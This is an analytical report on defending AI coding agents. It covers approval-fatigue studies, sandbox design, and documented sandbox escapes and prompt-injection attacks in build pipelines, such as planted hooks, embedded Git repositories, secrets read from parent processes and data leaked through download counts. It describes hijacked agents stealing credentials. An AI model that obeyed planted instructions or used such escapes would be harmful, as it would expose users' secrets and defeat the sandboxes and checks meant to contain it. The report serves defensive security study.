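A better way to measure attention is to plant a dangerous approval request. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

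The decline is consistent with habituation, though testers who reached their fiftieth request may have differed in other ways from those who saw the dangerous command early. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so developers at work might be more careful. Anthropic published the study to support making automatic approval the default, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, even if the true refusal rate were much higher than the measured 13.6%, these requests would not be a reliable defence.

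Developers describe their own habits somewhat more favorably. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About a third said they check the file named in the request, which would have falsely reassured them in the case of GhostApproval.

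Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code therefore can't replace reviewing actions, and a command that reads a secret may leave no trace in the code.

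Developers who knew about the risks didn't report closer review either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that warnings and training alone will fix the problem, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general.

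### Fewer requests

If long sessions wear people down, asking for approval less often should help. Sandboxes and automatic approval both reduce the number of requests, but people don't necessarily give the remaining ones more thought.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The first group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

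| | Every action | Model filters first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules set 114 of 140 to "ask", which left most decisions for them to make later. They then approved 67% of the requests for actions beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a category received no requests in it. But the rules group also blocked less overall, even counting the actions that "never" blocked automatically. The study doesn't establish why, but people may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the danger.

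Yan's results are a reason not to assume that fewer requests make people more careful. They don't rule out a benefit in a long coding session, because 18 requests are probably too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic's testers may have felt. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### Asking only about irreversible or outward actions

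A harness could also request approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that reach beyond the user's computer. Yan's rules roughly follow this design, since everything outside the four categories ran automatically, and they performed worst of the three. Developers might do better, since 77% in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. The team recommends that requests show whether and how an action can be undone, but it did not test such a dialog.

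This design depends on the harness correctly identifying which actions are reversible, and GhostApproval's edit looked like a reversible change to a project file. A harness that skipped approval requests for project edits without first resolving links would have changed the developer's login file without asking her. The project's version control would not have shown the change, because the file was outside the project. If a vendor drops requests for project edits, its harness therefore needs to resolve each path before making the edit.

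### Better information in the dialog

None of these studies tested resolved paths on people, or compared a harness warning placed above the model's description with one placed below it. Joshi tested that his harness displays its reason first, but not whether anyone responds to it. The nearest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four dialogs. Each volunteer answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

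| Dialog | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Adds the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Adds the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

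Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. In the invoice example, the last dialog also stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this arrangement than with the log, but the arrangement may have made no difference, since the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either dialog.

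Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. If only one in 2,000 were unsafe, they would probably pay less attention, and the extra facts might help less. The dialogs also gave them correct information, which a real harness would have to work out. In a separate test, the team's monitoring program detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a person can't judge a consequence that the program misses. Exact tool-call details would not have been enough against GhostApproval either, because the path in the call was misleading.

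A harness also has to interpret the user's answer. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may have been tired or in a hurry. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new method respected his refusals. The team suggests letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out the whole approach. None of these studies has tested that option on users.

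## Sandboxes and network limits

Rules, classifiers and approval requests assess a command before it runs. A sandbox limits what the command can do while running, so it can still protect the user if those checks wrongly allow a harmful command. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor can use Seatbelt, the sandboxing framework built into macOS. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, an open-source program that starts other programs with restricted access to the computer.

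### What the operating system enforces

When the agent runs the cloned project's tests, the harness sets operating system rules for which folders the command may write to, which files it may not read and how it may reach the network. The operating system then checks every attempt to open a file or a connection against these rules. The model takes no part in these checks, so they still apply even if planted text has led it to treat an action as safe.

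Any program that the command starts has the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners as examples in Codex. The limits therefore block attacks that are not visible in the text of a command. If the developer approves a command that only mentions tests, and the tests start a script that tries to change her list of login keys, the write fails.

Limits on reading are often looser than limits on writing. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. Users can block or mask particular files and environment variables. A command that reads a masked credential gets a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value only in requests to approved hosts. A hostile install script that copies the placeholder therefore gets nothing useful. Masking requires an experimental setting that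 lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked files completely.

The same proxy enforces the network limits. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command on Linux has no network connection of its own, and on macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the user's lists of allowed and denied domains.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

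If a sandbox restricts file writes but leaves the network open, planted text can still lead the agent to read the developer's login keys and send them to an attacker, because doing so doesn't require changing any files.

If a sandbox restricts network access but not file writes, a command can add a line to the terminal's startup file. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic gives the same reason for restricting both, and warns that an exception to one restriction can undo the other.

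### Profiles, containers and virtual machines

The sandboxes described so far apply an operating-system profile to each command. A developer can also run the whole harness inside a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a virtual machine has its own kernel.

| | Strength | Cost | What it leaves open |
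|---|---|---|---|
| Per-command profile | Confines shell commands and the programs they start | Little setup, but some tools fail | The harness's own tools, tool servers and hooks |
| Container | Confines the whole harness, but a kernel flaw could let an attacker out | Someone has to maintain an image and choose what it can access | Credentials and folders inside the container, and allowed network traffic |
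| Virtual machine | Adds a separate kernel | A second system to run and supply with tools | Shared folders, supplied credentials and allowed network traffic |

Anthropic's sandbox runtime and gVisor are intermediate options. The sandbox runtime, still in beta, applies an operating-system profile to the entire Claude Code process. gVisor, which Gemini CLI supports, places a second kernel between a container and the host and runs that kernel as an ordinary program.

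Anthropic considers the per-command profile insufficient for fully unattended runs because it does not cover file tools, tool servers or hooks. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex credentials.

Docker advertises a small virtual machine for agents with "no path back to the host". But according to Docker's *Default security posture*, the agent edits the user's real project folder by default, and its changes appear on the host immediately. If an editor on the host then runs one of those files, the code runs outside the virtual machine, so the machine's separate kernel doesn't protect the host.

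### Defaults in four products

The vendors' documentation describes these defaults.

| Product and date | Sandbox on by default? | Where commands can write | What they can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | No | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Most of the computer | No domains allowed at first; a new one needs approval |
| Codex CLI, June 2026 | Yes | Workspace and temporary folders | Reads allowed; users can block chosen paths | Off |
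| Gemini CLI on macOS, August 2026 | No | Project folder | Most files | Open |
| Cursor, November 2026 | Yes, for shell commands that can run in it | Workspace and temporary folders | Files outside the workspace too, including login keys | Built-in list of nearly 100 domains and patterns |

For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the last three columns apply once the user turns on the sandbox. The Gemini CLI row comes from Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. It shows the first of the two failures above, because the default macOS profile restricts writing but leaves reading and the network open, though Google also offers stricter profiles. The Cursor row draws on Cursor's *Run Modes* and *sandbox.json reference*. In October 2026, Cursor added a mode that prompts the user before the agent reads outside the workspace, but it isn't the default.

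Some commands may run outside a sandbox even when it is enabled. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, the harness runs commands without it by default. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user must normally approve the retry, unless an existing rule already allows the command. A developer who once allowed all `curl` commands, which transfer data over the network, may therefore have also allowed them to run outside the sandbox. Users can disable these retries.

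### Trusted programs that run what the agent wrote

A coding agent must be able to write to the project, and many programs outside the sandbox read project files and act on them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes how this let agents escape the sandboxes of several products. The authors' employer, Pillar Security, published the seven findings in July.

| Product | What got past the limits | Vendor's response |
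|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent changed the project's Python interpreter, and the editor's Python extension ran it | Fixed (GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c) |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name led the editor's Git extension to run a program | Fixed in version 3.0.0; CVE pending |
| Cursor | The agent wrote a hook into the project's `.claude` settings, and Cursor ran it | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
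| Antigravity | The agent wrote an editor task that the host later ran | Valid but downgraded as difficult to exploit |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox with high privileges | Fixed (GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc) |
| Codex CLI | A command approved by name had options with dangerous side effects | Rated high severity; fixed in version 0.95.0; CVE pending |
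| Antigravity | The macOS profile allowed everything it didn't explicitly forbid | Valid but downgraded as difficult to exploit |

The first four findings have the same cause. In the Python case, the agent was allowed to write to the virtual environment, a folder inside the project that holds a copy of Python and the project's packages. To find out what was installed, Cursor's Python extension ran the interpreter from that folder outside the sandbox. The extension relied on the folder's contents having come from the user. The Docker case is similar, except that the agent can give the trusted program work directly instead of leaving a file for it.

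The last two rows describe other mistakes: an incomplete list of forbidden actions and a command check that looked only at the command's name. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the difference by writing that the common pattern covers "almost every case".

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google downgraded the two Antigravity issues. In one reply, Google said an attack would need social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing planted text. That is a fair reason to consider an attack less likely, but developers most need the sandbox when they open an unfamiliar repository, and the lower rating doesn't make the boundary more reliable. Pillar's overview lists no fix for either issue.

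Pillar sells a product that monitors these handoffs between agents and trusted programs, so it has an interest in presenting them as a major risk. There is good evidence for the flaws, because the vendors fixed five of them and Google accepted the other two as valid. The overview doesn't describe an attack on a real victim.

### Settings written inside the sandbox

A harness reads its own settings outside the sandbox, so the harness itself can be the trusted program. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber found ways to exploit this in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex (*The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1*). Their company, Cymulate, dates the disclosure to 7 April 2026.

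Claude Code's Linux sandbox protected a project's settings file from changes only if the file existed when the sandbox started. Most projects have no such file, so a sandboxed command could create one containing a hook, which Claude Code would run outside the sandbox at the start of the next session. Cymulate reported the flaw, CVE-2026-25725, on 5 January, and Anthropic fixed it sixteen days later in version 2.1.2. Its severity score is 7.7 out of 10. While a command runs, Claude Code now puts an empty, read-only placeholder wherever a protected file is missing.

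Gemini CLI's container had write access to the user's personal settings folder. A command inside the container could add a startup hook that would run on the host the next time the user started Gemini CLI in any folder. It could also immediately steal the user's Google account token, which was stored in the same settings folder. On Windows, Gemini CLI also looked in the project folder for the program that starts the container, so a hostile project could supply its own program, which would run before the sandbox existed. Google acknowledged the report in January but had not released a fix or announced a decision when Cymulate published its findings.

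Codex's file-editing tool could create the project's `.codex` settings folder if none existed. The new settings could name a notification command, which Codex runs outside the sandbox after each agent turn. OpenAI closed the report as informational on 24 February. It considered prompt injection out of scope and said that changes to these settings need the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that no approval request appeared when the folder didn't exist.

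OpenAI's first reason is weak because a sandbox is supposed to limit the damage regardless of how the model came to request an action. The second is a dispute about what the software does. Cymulate says it has a video of the whole attack, and OpenAI's documentation from June describes `.codex` as read-only "when it exists as a directory". That wording is consistent with Cymulate's account but doesn't establish that the attack still works. Cymulate also has a commercial interest, since it sells simulations of these attacks.

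Vendors have since protected more of the files that start programs. Cursor blocks sandboxed commands from changing Git hooks, editor tasks and the JSON settings in `.claude`. Those commands can still write to Cursor's own folders of rules, skills and helper agents, so an attacker can use a prompt injection to leave instructions there for a later session. Claude Code also blocks writes to its skill and helper-agent folders.

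Cohen and colleagues criticise lists of forbidden actions as "always one entry short", and a list of protected files has the same weakness. The assumption behind CVE-2026-25725 also remains in Anthropic's sandbox runtime as a documented limitation. On Linux, the runtime works out which files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't protect files in a repository that the agent creates or clones during the session. Anthropic advises users to review such repositories after an unattended run.

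### CVE-2026-26268, an ordinary Git operation

Git has its own hooks, separate from a harness's hooks. They are scripts that Git runs at set points, such as just before it records a commit. Cloning a project doesn't copy its hooks, so a stranger's hooks don't arrive with the code. CVE-2026-26268, a vulnerability in Cursor, bypassed this protection.

*Spring 2026 AI Coding Agent Vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises Novee's research on a flaw in Cursor, which Novee disclosed on 28 April. The attacker put a bare repository inside an ordinary one. A bare repository contains Git's records without a working copy of the files, and it can look like any other folder. The bare repository was part of the project's contents, so cloning the project also copied its hook scripts. When Cursor's agent ran an operation such as a commit in that folder, Git found the embedded repository and ran its hook with all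 the developer's permissions.

The agent requested a normal Git operation, and Git behaved as designed. The assumption that a familiar command runs only familiar code was wrong, because the folder where the command ran determined what other code would run. The agent could trigger the hook during routine work, although planted text could make it more likely to enter the affected folder.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5. According to the same summary, Cursor now restricts Git operations to the project's main repository and checks where hooks are before running them. The flaw's severity score in the summary is 9.9 out of 10.

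It also argues that Codex was never vulnerable, but it reports no test. A hook started by a sandboxed Git command would inherit the command's limits, so Codex's sandbox would probably have kept it from changing files outside the workspace or using the network. The hook could still have damaged the project. If the editor's own Git extension had started it instead, as in one of Pillar's findings, the agent's sandbox would not have applied.

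### Tools inside the harness process

When a model runs a shell command, the harness starts a new process and can place limits on it. When the model uses a built-in tool to read a file or fetch a page, the harness often does the work in its own process, which those limits don't cover.

In Claude Code, a sandbox setting that blocks reading a secrets file doesn't stop the built-in file reader, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the built-in web fetcher. Both tools follow permission rules, so a developer has to write each restriction there as well as in the sandbox settings.

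Google's Antigravity had a more serious version of this gap. Particle.news' *Google Patches Antigravity Flaw That Let Prompt Injection Break the Sandbox* describes a built-in tool that searched for files by name. The tool passed the model's search text to another program without checking it properly, and that text could include an option that started other programs. The harness treated the search as a built-in tool, so it ran the search before Strict Mode's limits took effect. Pillar Security reported the flaw in January, and Google fixed it on 28 February.

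Checking the search text fixes that tool. Running the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's runtime also limits built-in tools that nobody has found a flaw in yet.

### Data that leaves through an allowed domain

A list of allowed domains controls which hosts a command can contact, but not what it sends there or who can read it afterwards. A developer may allow `github.com` so that her agent can download packages. If the agent is hijacked, it could use her login to post her keys in a public GitHub comment, where anyone could read them. Data also left through an allowed domain in CVE-2026-54316.

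Cursor's default list of allowed domains includes GitHub, GitLab and every subdomain of `googleapis.com`. The list suits developers who install many packages, but it includes services where strangers can store and collect data.

The proxy can also let traffic through to a destination it should block. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it relies on the hostname the command supplies. In domain fronting, a program names an allowed host when it connects but addresses the encrypted request to a different host at the same provider. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to do this, and recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic where the risk justifies it. Codex's optional proxy checks that a hostname doesn't resolve to a private address, but OpenAI warns that an attacker might change where the hostname resolves after the check.

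A shorter list of allowed domains reduces these risks. OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex automatically allows OpenAI's domains and one Microsoft sign-in domain, and blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin. It also restricts web search to OpenAI's stored copies of pages. Even an ideal list wouldn't keep the agent's data on the computer, because the harness sends the files the agent reads to the model's provider.

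### What sandboxing costs and saves

Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own testing. Claude Almanac's *Claude Code Security and Sandbox* attributes the figure to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. With that reduction, a developer who would have answered 2,000 prompts would answer 320. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per decision with their most informative dialog, and at that pace careful review would take about 3 hours instead of 18.

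The 84% figure measures the reduction in questions to the user and doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox prevented. It comes from the vendor and dates from before Claude Code reviewed actions automatically by default, so the reduction may be smaller for someone who already uses a classifier. In OpenAI's internal snapshot, about 93% of Codex's actions stayed inside the sandbox, which suggests that large reductions are plausible. The sandbox also limits the harm from commands that nobody reviews.

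The main drawback is that some ordinary tools stop working. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect because they ignore the proxy. On macOS, Git can't reach a remote repository over SSH, a common way to log in to code hosts. Some Git merges fail on any system because they need to replace a protected file. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so Windows users need a Linux subsystem, a container or a virtual machine.

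Permission settings can also lead to unnecessary approval requests. In the Cursor forum thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a reply says that the agent may request general network access without knowing which domains are already allowed. Cursor then asks the user for approval even if the command needs only an allowed domain.

When a tool doesn't work inside the sandbox, users often exempt it, which gives it their full access. Anthropic warns that if the exempt command runs a script in the project, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. This recreates the flaw that Pillar found, but through the user's own settings. If the tool needs only one more folder or host, allowing just that is safer.

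## Coding agents that run unattended in build pipelines

A build pipeline is the automation that tests a project's code and prepares its releases. Many projects now run coding agents in their pipelines, for example to review proposed changes or sort bug reports. On a public project, a stranger may be able to start such an agent by filing a report, and nobody is there to answer its approval requests.

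### How an outsider's text reaches the agent

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs jobs defined in workflow files in the repository. Each file also lists the events that trigger those jobs, such as a new issue or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, which may hold a token for the repository, cloud credentials and a token for publishing packages.

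Suppose the owners of the cloned project want an agent to label new bug reports. They have to choose its tools in advance. When someone opens an issue, GitHub starts a job that puts the issue's text into the agent's prompt. The runner holds the API key billed for the model's use. If the issue contains instructions and the model follows them, the attacker can use the agent's tools on a machine that holds the project's credentials.

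By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository. Some projects use a trigger that provides the secrets anyway, and a job that starts when someone opens an issue can use any secrets its workflow references.

Attackers can also rehearse injections, because a public repository's workflow file shows the agent's tools and permissions, and often its prompt. Microsoft (2026) found someone testing injections on a fork of a large documentation project, where an agent could search files, read them and open pull requests. An issue disguised as a feature request led the agent to add an invisible image tag to a page. If a maintainer had merged the change, the page would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the person used the fork to find out which texts worked before disclosing or exploiting them. Rehearsing this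 way gives an attacker much the same advantages as the participants in Gray Swan's competition had.

### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack he had developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. It worked on three vendors' agents. His post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), calls the attack "Comment and Control" after "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct hijacked computers. In this attack, GitHub carries both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data, so the attacker needs no server.

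| Agent | Where the planted text was | Where the credentials appeared | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | Rated it 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | A public comment | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
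| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | A hidden comment in an issue | A file in the agent's own pull request | Called it a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

In all three cases, the agent read an outsider's text, could run commands, shared a runner with credentials and could write somewhere the attacker could read. The first two agents started automatically. Someone on the project had to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person saw only a harmless request because GitHub's web page didn't display the hidden comment.

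Copilot also had three safeguards that the other two lacked. The first removed secrets from the environment variables of shell commands, but the process that started the shell kept them, and a command could inspect that process. The second scanned the agent's changes for text that looked like a credential, but it missed credentials that the agent had encoded. The third was a firewall, which didn't stop the attack because it had to allow traffic to GitHub, where the agent delivers its work. GitHub at first closed the report, saying that the issue was known and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. It reopened the report after Guan showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the environment variable filter to prevent such an attack.

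Anthropic's fix blocked `ps`, a command that lists running processes and can reveal their environment variables. The secrets stayed in the same place, and Guan said the agent could read them another way. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

Two weeks later, Microsoft reported a very similar gap in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub. Anthropic had sandboxed the agent's shell commands and removed secrets from their environment. But the built-in file reader ran inside the harness's process, which still had the secrets. Text planted by Microsoft led the model to read them from a system file. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128, which refuses to read several such files.

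Google's fix is also limited. Protective instructions made static attacks succeed less often in Reflection's tests, but Guan told SecurityWeek that the Gemini agent still had the same tools. An attacker who can test attacks on a copy of the workflow has time to find wording that gets past the instructions.

Anthropic told Guan that its security reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That limit is reasonable if maintainers run the reviewer only on changes from people they trust. But changes from outsiders most need a security review, and a reviewer could check them without being able to run arbitrary commands.

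### Checking who started the run

By default, only people with write access to a repository can start Claude Code Action. In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, found that the check for write access also accepted every GitHub App, which is an automated account. RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that apps were treated as trustworthy because a repository's owners install them. However, anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository where it isn't installed. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by rejecting automated accounts by default.

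The Claude Code Action repository had a similar workflow, so an attacker could have changed the action's code, which other projects download and run.

RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues allowed anyone to start the agent. The documentation called this setting risky and recommended it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. An attacker could still steal the labelling job's token and use it to edit an issue that a trusted person had just opened. A second workflow, with access to a much stronger token, would then treat the edited text as the trusted person's request, because the harness checked who had opened the issue but not who had written its current text.

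Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the run starts. It also no longer publishes a summary of each run by default, because a hijacked agent could put secrets in it. RyotaK lists version 1.0.94 of the action as fixed, but still advises against letting strangers start the agent. By June, he had reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

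### Novee's findings in three products

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented his full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. He had tested the vendors' agents in their own repositories with default configurations, so the vendors couldn't attribute the results to a customer's mistake. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes the common fault, in which one part of the product marks something as safe and a later part uses it with more power than the first part accounted for.

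Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. The first was in a validator that ran 23 checks for hidden commands. It treated one Git option as harmless text, but Git read the option's value as the path of a program to run. Anthropic then removed the agent's shell access, but Meged obtained secrets through read commands that the harness approved automatically.

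The third flaw, CVE-2026-54316, let data leak through the web fetcher. According to MITRE's official record, *Claude Code* (2026), the harness approved every address on `huggingface.co`, a site where anyone can publish models, even if the workflow restricted the agent's tools. Hugging Face publicly counts downloads, so a hijacked agent could leak a secret by downloading an attacker's files in a pattern that encoded it in the counters.

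The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163 and has a severity score of 6.0. Wiz credits Novee with the report and dates Anthropic's advisory to 13 June. The CVE record covers only the leak through download counts, though some coverage applies its number to Meged's whole attack on Claude Code. Checking for that fix alone therefore reveals nothing about the validator.

**Gemini CLI.** Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two failures in unattended runs. Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded environment variables from it. If the job was reviewing an outsider's pull request, those variables could make the runner execute the outsider's code without any decision by the model. Separately, a mode that accepts every action ignored detailed limits on the agent's tools. Even if a maintainer had allowed only one harmless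 shell command, malicious instructions in an issue could lead the model to run any command.

Google published the advisory on 24 April and credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action fix both failures. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the advisory under CVE-2026-12537, but the CVE description published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, mentions only the environment file (*CVE-2026-12537*, 2026). OSV gives a severity score of 10.0 under version 3.1 of the standard scale, while INCIBE gives 10.0 under version 4 and 7.8 under version 3.

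The update made folder trust an explicit choice, which stopped some existing workflows from loading their settings. Google tells maintainers whose workflows process outside text to harden those workflows before setting a variable that declares the folder trusted. A maintainer who sets the variable just to get a broken job running again restores the old exposure.

Meged also found that secrets removed from a command's environment were still readable in the parent process, as they had been in Copilot. The advisory doesn't mention a fix for this.

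OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder, with more privileges the second time. During the first run, planted text could lead the agent to write to `AGENTS.md`, Codex's instruction file. The second run then loaded that file as trusted instructions. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and documented the file as an untrusted input.

Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities Meged found "have been patched", but Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, notes that other organisations with similar multi-pass workflows may still be vulnerable to the Codex attack. OpenAI fixed its own repository, so updating Codex wouldn't separate the workflow stages in anyone else's repository.

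| Product | Changed in the product | Left to each workflow's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Hugging Face leak fixed in version 2.1.163, after earlier patches for the other two flaws | Which tools and secrets the job receives |
| Gemini CLI | Folder trust and tool limits fixed in version 0.39.1 | Updating workflows that specify an older version, and deciding which folders to trust |
| Codex | No product change reported | Separating the stages |

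### One attack outside the laboratory

The attacks by Guan, RyotaK, Microsoft and Meged were demonstrations, but on 17 February 2026 criminals exploited a related weakness in the project behind Cline, another coding agent. According to RyotaK's timeline, the cause was a misconfiguration similar to the one he had reported to Anthropic a month earlier.

According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, which relies on The Hacker News for the details, the attackers compromised a workflow that used Claude Code Action and stole a token for publishing to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. They then released version 2.3.0 of Cline with an unauthorised agent inside. The release was available for about eight hours. The account doesn't include the number of people who installed it, but anyone who did was affected, even if they had never run an agent in a pipeline.

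Microsoft also saw injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. It describes no resulting theft from a real project, and the attempt on the documentation site took place in a fork.

There is no sign that anyone has exploited either of Novee's CVE-numbered flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation of CVE-2026-54316 when the record appeared on 23 June. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) still listed the Gemini CLI flaw as not known to be exploited on 15 November. These entries can miss attacks, particularly because a stolen key looks the same however the thief obtained it.

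### Testing the repairs against these cases

A read-only token would have kept the documentation agent from opening its pull request, but it would not have protected the model keys in Comment and Control or the npm token in the Cline attack, because an attacker can use those credentials without write access to the repository. A read-only token can also be less restrictive than it looks. The default Claude Code workflow that RyotaK examined had only read access to code, issues and pull requests, but it could also request an identity token, which Anthropic's server would exchange for a token that could change the code. Maintainers therefore need to check what a token can be exchanged for.

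Keeping secrets out of the job that reads outside text would have prevented far more of the damage. If the hijacked job at Cline had no way to reach the publishing token, the attackers could not have stolen it there, whatever the model did. The secrets have to be absent from the whole runner. Copilot, Gemini CLI and Claude Code Action all withheld them from shell commands but left them in the parent process, where the agent could still reach them.

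The key for calling the model is a hard secret to remove because the harness needs it. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and alerts for unusual use, which would limit the loss and help owners notice it. Keeping the key in a proxy outside the runner, much as Claude Code's sandbox does with masked credentials, would be safer. A hijacked agent could still run up a bill during the job, but it could not publish the key.

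Running the stages separately, with no shared writable folder, would have stopped the Codex attack, because the altered `AGENTS.md` would never have reached the second pass. It would not have stopped RyotaK's two-stage attack, because those workflows were already separate and the planted text passed between them in the issue. A later stage needs a fixed copy of whatever the trusted person wrote or approved. Anthropic roughly achieved this by ignoring later edits.

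Treating generated files as untrusted also addresses the Codex case, but only if the workflow enforces it, because a note in the documentation doesn't stop a harness from loading the file as instructions. For example, the second pass could use the last version of its instruction file that a maintainer reviewed. The Gemini CLI flaw and the pipeline variant of TrustFall show that files in an outsider's pull request need the same treatment, even though no agent generated them.

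Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of the ones it may not. This would have helped against the attack on Anthropic's security reviewer, which had no tool restrictions. But Gemini CLI did not enforce such a list in one mode, and Claude Code's web fetcher bypassed one for Hugging Face. Even a correct list can include a command that does more than it appears to. RyotaK found that a command for displaying an issue could also send data to an outside server. Anthropic now runs that command through a wrapper that accepts only an issue number.

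Microsoft advises maintainers to apply Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which combines several of these fixes. Under the rule, a workflow may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The jobs in Comment and Control had all three. Communication is probably the hardest to remove, since data left these jobs through comments, logs, run summaries, a committed file and download counts. A job that labels strangers' issues can't avoid untrusted input either, so its owners should start by removing the secrets.

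## Agents with access to mail, browsers and long-term memory

A mail assistant's user can't remove the private data, as maintainers often can with the secrets in a pipeline job that reads strangers' text, because her private messages and the strangers' text arrive in the same mailbox. If the assistant also sends replies, it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and the ability to communicate externally, and under the Rule of Two an agent should not have all three.

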